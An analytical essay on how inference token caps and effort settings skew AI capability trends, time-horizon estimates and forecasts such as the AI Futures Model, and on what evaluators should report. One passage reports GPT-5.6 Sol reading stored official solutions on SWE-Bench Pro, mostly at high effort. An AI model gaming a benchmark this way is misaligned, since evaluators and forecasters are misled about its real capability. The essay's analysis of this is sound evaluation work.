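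Time horizons were also longer under the higher token cap. At the July frontier, the 80 percent horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI describes one recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's earlier report, the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. If the suite hasn't changed since then, 14 hours is an extrapolation. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI wrote that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

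A standard fit doesn't work in that situation because the data don't show where the model would begin to fail. In July, AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme parameter values and can give a finite horizon even when a model solves almost everything. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon depends partly on the size of the penalty.

Mythos Preview's results also show that human time only loosely predicts token use. The model needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours, but no model finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For some models and tasks, then, the longest tasks aren't the first to exceed the cap.

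### Two exponents

Raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, and the frontier horizon became 7 times as long. If the two are related by a power law, the exponent is

log(7) / log(20) ≈ 0.65.

For the model whose time horizon went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the exponent is about 0.60. With an exponent of 0.65, doubling the tokens makes the horizon 57 percent longer, and doubling the horizon takes 2.9 times the tokens.

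The exponent has probably risen over time. If the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller cap and advanced 60 percent faster at the larger one, the ratio between the two horizons would grow 2.9-fold a year. The ratio is 7 now, so it would have been about 2.4 a year earlier, which gives an exponent of about 0.3. A forecaster therefore can't apply the current exponent of 0.65 to older models or assume it will hold for future ones.

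The exponent of 0.65 can't be compared directly with AISI's range for γ, which starts at 0.7, because 0.65 describes how much longer the horizon gets with more tokens, while γ describes how many more tokens a longer task requires. If tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon would grow as the 1/γ power of the cap, an exponent between 1.0 and 1.4. Multiplying the cap by 20 would then make the horizon between 20 and 72 times as long, compared with the 7 times that AISI found.

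The exponents also describe different changes. To estimate γ, AISI compared short tasks with long ones, using only the successful run on each that took the fewest tokens. The 0.65 exponent comes from giving the same models different budgets. A larger budget helps only runs that would have succeeded with more tokens, not those in which the model misunderstands the task or lacks a necessary skill. An 80 percent horizon also requires most runs to finish, including many that take far more tokens than the most efficient one.

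The invented model above has γ = 1, but its horizon grows only 7.5-fold between the two caps, an exponent of 0.67. Its horizon would grow almost in proportion to tokens at very small caps and level off at 8 hours at very large ones. The measured exponent is an average over the part of this curve between the two caps.

### Larger tasks and more spending per hour of work

When tokens per task rise, a model may be doing bigger jobs or using more compute on jobs of the same size. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that only an increase in compute per unit of human work should count as inference scaling. If such increases keep making AI systems more expensive relative to people, progress that relies on them ends when the systems cost as much as the people they replace, whereas progress through larger tasks at a constant fraction of human cost can continue.

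Greenblatt considered the longest horizon achievable at each budget. For people, twice the money pays for twice the working time, so horizon rises in proportion to cost. He expects AI models to follow a similar line on short tasks, then level off. Better models stay on the line up to longer tasks. He suggests that beyond the point where a model levels off, each eightfold increase in inference compute might still double the horizon on easily checked work. AISI's exponent implies that an eightfold increase raises the horizon about 3.9-fold, which is between doubling and full proportionality.

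AISI's 20-fold increase in budget can be split in the same way. Frontier tasks became 7 times as long, so the allowance per hour of human work, measured at the horizon, rose 20 / 7, or about 2.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 65 percent of the increase went to larger tasks and 35 percent to a higher allowance per hour. This split is rough because the caps are upper limits, and actual use may have been lower.

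Even the larger budget is cheap compared with human labour. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At an assumed $100 an hour, 14 hours of an expert's work would cost $1,400. The run costs come from an earlier set of models and tasks, but they suggest that AI could become much more expensive for such work before it cost as much as a person.

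The two kinds of growth look misleadingly similar in a fit. The following figures are invented:

| Model | Horizon | Tokens on a task of that length | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| Newer, doing larger tasks at the same rate | 8 hours | 8 million | 1 million |
| Newer, using more tokens per hour of work | 8 hours | 64 million | 8 million |

A forecaster who regresses log horizon on log tokens per task gets a slope of 1 for the larger-tasks case and 0.5 for the case with more tokens per hour. Tokens therefore seem to matter most in the larger-tasks case, even though the model uses no more tokens per human hour than before. If the forecaster uses tokens per human hour as the variable instead, the larger-tasks case shows no increase in inference, and the forecaster attributes the whole improvement to training compute or better methods.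 In the other case, tokens per human hour rise eightfold as the horizon lengthens.

That still doesn't show that the larger token budget caused the improvement. An evaluator would have to run both models on the same tasks at several budgets. If the newer model's horizon fell from 8 hours to 1 hour when it was limited to 1 million tokens per human hour, the longer horizon depended on the larger budget; if it stayed at 8 hours, it didn't. The evaluator would need to record how long each task takes a human and how many tokens each run used, including failed runs.

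A fixed cap makes this comparison harder. At 2.5 million tokens, a 15-minute task gets 10 million tokens per human hour, while a 12-hour task gets about 208,000. An allowance proportional to task length would treat them equally. The cost-capped analysis in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* limited spending in this way and found almost the same rate of progress, which supports Greenblatt's guess that most of the 2025 gains came from doing larger tasks.

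In the comments on Redwood Research's post, Ord compared this picture with METR's data. On short tasks, the horizon seemed to rise much faster than cost, in some cases as its fifth power. Ord thought this would strengthen the case for treating that range separately. But unlike in Greenblatt's picture, newer models did not always do better at every cost. The cost curves of most of OpenAI's reasoning models crossed, so a newer model was cheaper than an older one at some horizons and more expensive at others.

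Greenblatt replied that those curves come from cutting long runs short. An agent that leaves part of its work until near the end of a large budget, as GPT-5 does, will look bad at a small one even if it could have worked faster. Ord agreed. The same problem affects the horizons AISI published in July, because AISI estimated them from the success rates of runs cut off at each budget. If models had planned for 2.5 million tokens, the horizon at that budget would probably have been longer and the exponent smaller than 0.65.

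### METR's limits

METR doesn't state its token limit when describing its method. It says agents work "up to a token and time limit" and that staff later check whether each model had enough tokens. If that check works, the limit should rise with the needs of newer models and distort the trend less than a fixed cap would. But without the number, outsiders can't tell how often METR's runs hit the limit or compare its budgets with AISI's.

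The two organisations' trends are still close. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's 80 percent horizons, compared with 4.7 months on its own cyber tasks. This doesn't show that the token cap has no effect, because the tasks also differ. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest scaling at high token budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

A shortage of long tasks limits METR's measurements of the strongest models. The suite METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a larger factor than the sevenfold effect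 of AISI's caps. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's doubling time has nevertheless been fairly stable under other changes to the method. Switching to the January suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which makes the trend about 23 percent steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

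An error that multiplies every model's horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the slope of the line, but a token cap does because it usually limits newer models more than older ones. AISI's 60 percent is therefore a large effect compared with those found in these checks, though it applies to a different set of tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring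 philosophical arguments.

Adding long tasks doesn't guarantee that each doubling of the time horizon reflects the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far, so doubling the horizon at 100 hours could be much easier or harder than doubling it at 5 hours. Long tasks also need larger token budgets, but extra tokens may help less with judgment, since AISI finds the largest gains where agents can check their own work.

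### A doubling time as an input to forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses time horizons to forecast when AI will automate AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project's AI Futures Model lets a user enter the horizon's doubling time as of the end of 2025 and calculates when AI will reach milestones such as the superhuman AI researcher, a system that can automate all AI research and development.

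With the other settings at their spring 2026 defaults, a doubling time of two months put this milestone in July 2027, and one month put it in January 2027. A trend 60 percent steeper than a two-month doubling doubles every 1.25 months. Interpolating between these dates moves the milestone four or five months earlier than July 2027, with no change in the AI systems themselves.

The effect is larger with slower doubling and more distant targets. As a simpler calculation than the AI Futures Model, suppose a forecaster extends AISI's trends at a constant rate to an 80 percent horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year:

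| Token cap | Horizon now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 10.0 | 47 months |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 7.2 | 21 months |

The larger cap brings the date forward by 26 months. About 18 of those come from the steeper trend and 8 from the longer starting horizon. The second row uses the illustrative figure of 2.9 months, so the exact dates aren't very reliable.

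Evaluators could not keep either cap until then. If 50 million tokens are enough for a 14-hour task, AISI's law implies that a 2,000-hour task needs between 1.6 and 7 billion. Evaluators already allow well over 50 million. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. A forecast of automated research should assume the budget an AI company would be willing to pay for, which is probably closer to these figures than to 2.5 million tokens.

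The doubling-time input does not adjust for whether the horizons were measured with inference budgets of 2.5 million or 50 million tokens, so users have to make any correction before entering a number. It is unclear whether the AI Futures Project made one when it chose its default. Making METR's trend 60 percent steeper, as in AISI's comparison, would probably overcorrect, because METR checks that models have enough tokens and AISI deliberately made its smaller cap restrictive.

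## GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4: proposals for fixing and reporting budgets

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a month after GPT-5.4, and its launch table suggests a modest improvement. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) opens with nine benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by a median of 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 scores 58.6 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for GPT-5.4. In June, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that a table of top scores hides most of the progress, because GPT-5.5 looks much better when both models use the same number of tokens.

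In a footnote, OpenAI gives the effort setting for its GPT models ("xhigh") but no token counts. It does report that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on three coding benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. If scores rise by c points for each tenfold increase in tokens, then

gap at equal tokens = gap in top scores + c · log(older model's tokens / newer model's tokens).

In a hypothetical case modelled on this release, the older model scores 70 with 1 million tokens per task and the newer one scores 71 with 250,000. Both gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The newer model costs twice as much per token, as GPT-5.5 did according to SemiAnalysis.

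| Convention | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score of each | 70 (1 million tokens) | 71 (250,000 tokens) | 1 |
| Equal dollars | 67 (500,000 tokens) | 71 (250,000 tokens) | 4 |
| Equal tokens | 64 (250,000 tokens) | 71 (250,000 tokens) | 7 |

SemiAnalysis also describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first scale-up of pretraining since GPT-4.5. If the newer model in the example used ten times the training compute, a forecaster would conclude that a tenfold increase adds 1, 4 or 7 points, depending on the convention. The bias formula gives the same answer, since b is 7, c is 10 and d is −0.6. Leaving out inference budgets made training compute or algorithms look too powerful with the first reasoning models, but here it makes training compute seem to have almost no effect.

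The "top score" is itself ambiguous. OpenAI sells more expensive Pro versions of both models, and charges six times as much per token for GPT-5.5 Pro as for GPT-5.5. Anyone compiling top scores has to decide whether Pro is a setting of the same model. OpenAI's table shows what depends on that decision:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
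| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GeneBench (genetics data analysis) | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 0.1 | −1.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam the ranking reverses, and on the hardest mathematics problems most of the lead disappears.

### Brown's case for curves

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that evaluators replace single scores with curves of performance against compute. He also wants developers to revise their preparedness frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for, to allow for realistic use of large budgets.

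The second proposal is based on an estimate by Brown (2026), in the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, that safety evaluations typically use less than $100 of inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Going from $100 to $10 million takes five tenfold increases. If the score for a dangerous skill rose by 5 points with each one, a $100 evaluation would understate the skill by 25 points.

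Few attackers have $10 million, so the expensive end of the curve isn't always the relevant one. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high budgets show what well-resourced actors could do, while low budgets show what everyone else could do. A published curve lets readers pick the budget that fits the threat they have in mind.

Brown also uses expensive runs to predict what cheap ones will be able to do, since a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a 10,000-fold fall in a year. Even on ARC-AGI-1, the cost of a high score fell about 200,000-fold in 19 months, or about 2,200-fold a year. Brown's timetable is probably too fast for most tasks, but expensive runs would still give a developer some warning.

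### Top scores and fixed caps

It is common to report each model's best score across its settings. Epoch AI does this for its capabilities index, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots the highest-scoring effort variant of each model. This keeps a badly chosen setting from lowering a model's score, but it doesn't show how much inference compute the best run used.

Fixed caps are meant to give every model the same allowance, but in practice the allowance often varies. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models 16,384 output tokens and each reasoning model the maximum its developer discloses. A developer who raises that maximum also raises the model's budget on the benchmark. For agents, Artificial Analysis instead caps turns, at 500 per task on AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects, and 50 on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine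 business software.

Models also use different shares of the same cap. One may finish in 20 turns and another in 400, and a table that gives only the cap makes their usage look equal. A cap that is more than enough one year can be too small for the longer tasks that models attempt the next, as happened with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens.

### Score against cost

ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task. Under its testing policy, it often tests a model at several reasoning levels, and its leaderboard connects the results with a line. The plot shows cost differences that a list of top scores would leave out. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 percent at $1.87 per task, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent at $13.62, about seven times the cost.

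ARC Prize may leave out a reasoning level when timeouts prevent a complete run. This happens more often at high levels, so the most expensive points on a curve are the most likely to be missing. The policy requires ARC Prize to explain such omissions. It also limits each semi-private run to $10,000, or $100 per task on a set of 100 tasks.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. On 100 tasks, a score near 85 percent has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a small difference between neighbouring reasoning levels may be noise.

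Artificial Analysis covers many more benchmarks, but gives only one cost for the whole suite. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting cost, time and output tokens per task for every model. It lists effort settings as separate entries, as it did for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November. It is the most useful public source for a forecaster who needs a score and a token count from the same run.

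The average depends on how the tasks are weighted, however. In June, Artificial Analysis divided the totals for the suite by the number of tasks. Of the roughly 5,200 tasks in the current suite, 4,000 are questions from two tests, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, so a simple average would mostly reflect how long a model takes to answer a question, and very little of how much it spends on a software project. By November the company was weighting cost per task by each test's share of the index, which reduces the two sets of questions to a quarter of the figure. A forecaster who compared June's costs with November's could mistake the new formula for a change in the models.

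### Matched budgets and minimum informative budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability over a range of inference compute and document the protocol, including how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets. For tracking progress over time, they recommend comparing models at matched budgets within a large shared range.

The third recommendation is the most important for a fit to training compute. With matched budgets, log(inference) is the same for every model, so d is zero and the bias disappears. The forecaster must still choose which budget to match, and where curves differ in slope, the fit depends on that choice. Reporting the fit at two budgets, say 100,000 and 10 million tokens, would show whether the choice matters.

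At the same number of tokens, GPT-5.5 costs twice as much to run as GPT-5.4. Matching tokens is right for an equation that includes them, but a company choosing between the models would rather match dollars.

Testing models across a wide range of budgets is expensive, so evaluators want to know how large a budget is sufficient. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it aims to define by checking whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it can solve at all) has stopped rising as compute increases. AISI also reports reach and reliability against budget, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

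To check that reach has stopped rising, an evaluator has to run past the point where it stopped. The result may also not hold for later models. On FrontierMath, a budget that was enough for GPT-5 would have cut off later models while they were still improving. Evaluators would have to repeat the check for each generation, at least on the tasks where long runs help most.

### Telling the model its budget

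If an evaluator cuts off long runs afterward, the resulting curves can't show how a model would plan for a smaller budget. Telling the model its limit in advance avoids this problem and is a fairer test of what it can do within that limit. Artificial Analysis does this on AA-Briefcase, where the prompt allows the agent up to 500 steps to complete the task. Steps are a loose unit, though, because an agent can write a sentence or several pages in each.

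An evaluator who wants a whole curve this way has to run the model again at every budget. The extra runs add relatively few tokens because the budgets grow by multiples. Runs at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens use at most 11.1 million tokens per task, 11 percent more than the largest run alone. A more serious drawback is that the result mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to manage a budget.

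### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Nobody can afford to run every safety test at $10 million, so Brown wants evaluators to project results from smaller budgets. AISI is developing methods for this and lists the feasibility of such forecasts as an open question.

Scores at much larger budgets are hard to predict. Suppose a model scores 30, 38 and 46 percent with $1, $10 and $100 per task. With cost on a log scale, a straight line through these scores predicts 86 percent at $10 million, and a straight line through their log-odds predicts 83 percent. The two estimates are close, but both assume that the score keeps rising as spending grows by another five orders of magnitude. If the score stops rising at $1,000, it will be about 54 percent at $10 million.

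Sampling error adds to this. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the straight-line prediction has a standard error of about 13, so its 95 percent interval extends 25 points in either direction. Testing on more tasks would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't reveal a bend beyond $100. Tillman's account of compute extrapolation gives a reason to expect such a bend, since some models stop improving soon after they pass the amount of compute they used on practice tasks.

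An evaluator can at least test a method by predicting the result of the most expensive run it can afford before carrying it out. Accurate extrapolation over one order of magnitude is only modest evidence that the method will work over five. Brown acknowledges a similar limit for long runs, saying that the only way to know for certain how a model will behave after a month of work is to run it for a month.

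### Tokens, dollars and hours

Evaluators state their limits in different units, and each unit has its own faults.

Tokens are the closest to what the equation needs, and token counts don't change when a developer changes its prices. But developers split text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. For agents, it also matters which tokens an evaluator counts. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved at every effort setting. Input tokens accounted for 63 percent of the cost at low effort and 48 percent at xhigh, which an evaluator who counted only output tokens would miss.

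Dollars combine input, output and model size in one figure, and they're what buyers care about, but the same run can have several prices. OpenAI charges half its standard rate for GPT-5.5 when the customer can wait for the answers and two and a half times the standard rate for priority service, a fivefold difference for identical tokens. ARC Prize uses retail prices to avoid this ambiguity, but its figures for the o3 preview still changed when it switched to a different model's price. Changes in method can also affect the figures. Artificial Analysis revised its cost-per-task method on 30 July, which slightly raised its estimates.

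Response time matters to users, and it depends on the hardware, how busy the servers are and how much of the work runs in parallel. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, customers can pay 2.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 to generate tokens 1.5 times as fast, which changes the time and the price but not the number of tokens.

Sun and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the bill:

full cost = price of the tokens + w · (output tokens) / (3,600 · r).

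Here r is the model's speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage, which they set to the US average of $33.54. At 50 tokens per second, 100,000 output tokens take 33 minutes. At GPT-5.5's standard rate, the output costs $3 and the wait costs $18.63. For one model they studied in detail, waiting made up over 80 percent of the full cost at every setting. This method probably overstates the cost of waiting for people who do other work while an agent runs, but it shows that a ranking by price can differ from a ranking by full cost.

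Tokens per task would be a misleading budget for tasks that run in real time, because an answer can be wrong just by arriving late. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents on 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends, which doesn't pause while a model thinks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. *LOLPlay* cautions that these results don't isolate the effect of delay, and a difference of three tasks is small.

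### Why an effort label isn't a budget

When developers disclose anything about inference in a launch table, it's usually the effort setting, such as GPT-5.5's "xhigh". This label can't replace a token count in a forecast, and two models at "high" don't necessarily have the same inference budget.

Effort labels don't mean the same thing across models. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, "high" is the lowest setting that includes any reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe how the mechanisms for controlling effort also differ. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. Qwen3's developers enforce a budget by interrupting the model's reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalised the model in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem.

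Even for one model, the same change in setting can raise cost by different amounts on different benchmarks. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several settings on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks, and compared each model's costs on the tasks it solved at every setting. Going from low to xhigh multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. In the most extreme case, the most expensive setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

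A lower effort setting can also cost more than a higher one. With reasoning switched off, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort on tasks it could solve at either setting. It made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and each call added a charge for rereading the growing history. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at five effort settings on two programming tasks. On one of them, cost, turns and time did not rise steadily with the setting.

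Higher effort doesn't reliably raise the score. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models 200 questions about physical processes. From low to high effort, the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5 to 74 percent, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5 to 8 percent. The gap between them widened from 44 to 66 points.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high, and solved five it had failed. Sun and colleagues found some such losses for all eight models between their lowest and highest settings. But they ran each agent task only once per setting, and if each of Sol's 13 changed results were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 58 percent of the time. In a separate check with four runs, they found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. One run at the top setting is therefore an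 unreliable guide to what a model can solve, and the data don't show that xhigh made Sol worse at any particular task.

More troubling for capability curves, part of the apparent return on thinking came from looking up answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's stored history could contain the official solution, and Sol read that solution on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. The gain from looking up answers would still have been counted as an effect of inference compute in a fit that included token counts.

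Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only after an external check finds that the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut its cost by 17.4 percent. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because only their method gets a second attempt at failed tasks. Still, the result means that a model's true curve can lie above the line joining its effort settings. Sun and colleagues also ask developers to specify what each setting controls in terms of tokens, length of run and behaviour, which would make the labels much more useful to forecasters.

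### What to record, and how to use it

Hariri and colleagues argue that an evaluation tests a whole system: the model, the prompt, the stopping rule, the rule for choosing among answers, and any second model that acts as judge. The budget should include the judge's computation and any discarded attempts, since choosing the best of 100 answers still requires the model to generate all 100.

To fit scores to training compute, a forecaster needs the evaluator to report the exact model version, the effort setting, the budget cap, the input and output tokens used, the number of attempts, and the share of runs that hit the cap. How the forecaster can use a score depends on how the evaluator produced it.

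| Convention | Also record | Use in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Best score over settings | Which setting won on each benchmark, and its tokens | Without the tokens, don't read the time trend as better methods alone |
| One fixed cap | The unit of the cap | Compare only with scores under the same cap |
| Score against cost | Every point, and the price list used | Convert dollars to tokens at those prices |
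| Totals for a suite | The version of the suite and of the costing method | Pair only with the score from the same run |
| Matched budgets | The whole curve | Fit at two or more shared budgets |
| Announced budget | The wording of the announcement | Keep apart from runs cut off afterward |
| Projection | The budgets actually run | Enter as a forecast with its error, not as a score |

A forecaster can still test how much missing token counts matter. If a model might have used anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million tokens, its score at a common budget is uncertain by up to about 12 points, based on the largest average gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured. The forecaster can run the fit with both extremes to see whether the slope on training compute stays about the same.

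When a curve is still rising at the cap, AISI regards the score there as a lower bound on capability. Whether to treat it that way in a fit depends on the question. A score at 10 million tokens is an ordinary measurement if the fit concerns performance at that budget, but only a lower bound if it concerns what the model could do with a much larger one.

Statisticians handle minimums with censored regression. For an ordinary score y, the fit pays a penalty for missing in either direction. For a lower bound, it uses the probability that the true value is at least y:

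P(true value ≥ y) = Φ((ŷ − y) / σ),

where ŷ is the fit's prediction, σ is the typical error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a model scored 60 and was still improving, and σ is 5. A fit that predicts 70 gives this result a probability of 98 percent, so it pays almost no penalty. A fit that predicts 50 gives it 2 percent and pays a large one. An ordinary regression would have penalised both predictions equally.

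The difference matters most for recent models, which are more likely to still be improving when an evaluation stops. If these models also had the largest training runs, treating their scores as exact lowers the estimated return to training compute at high budgets. Dropping them would remove the frontier from the data. However, lower bounds can't determine a ranking. If one model reached 60 and another 65 and both were still improving, the first might score higher at ten times the budget.
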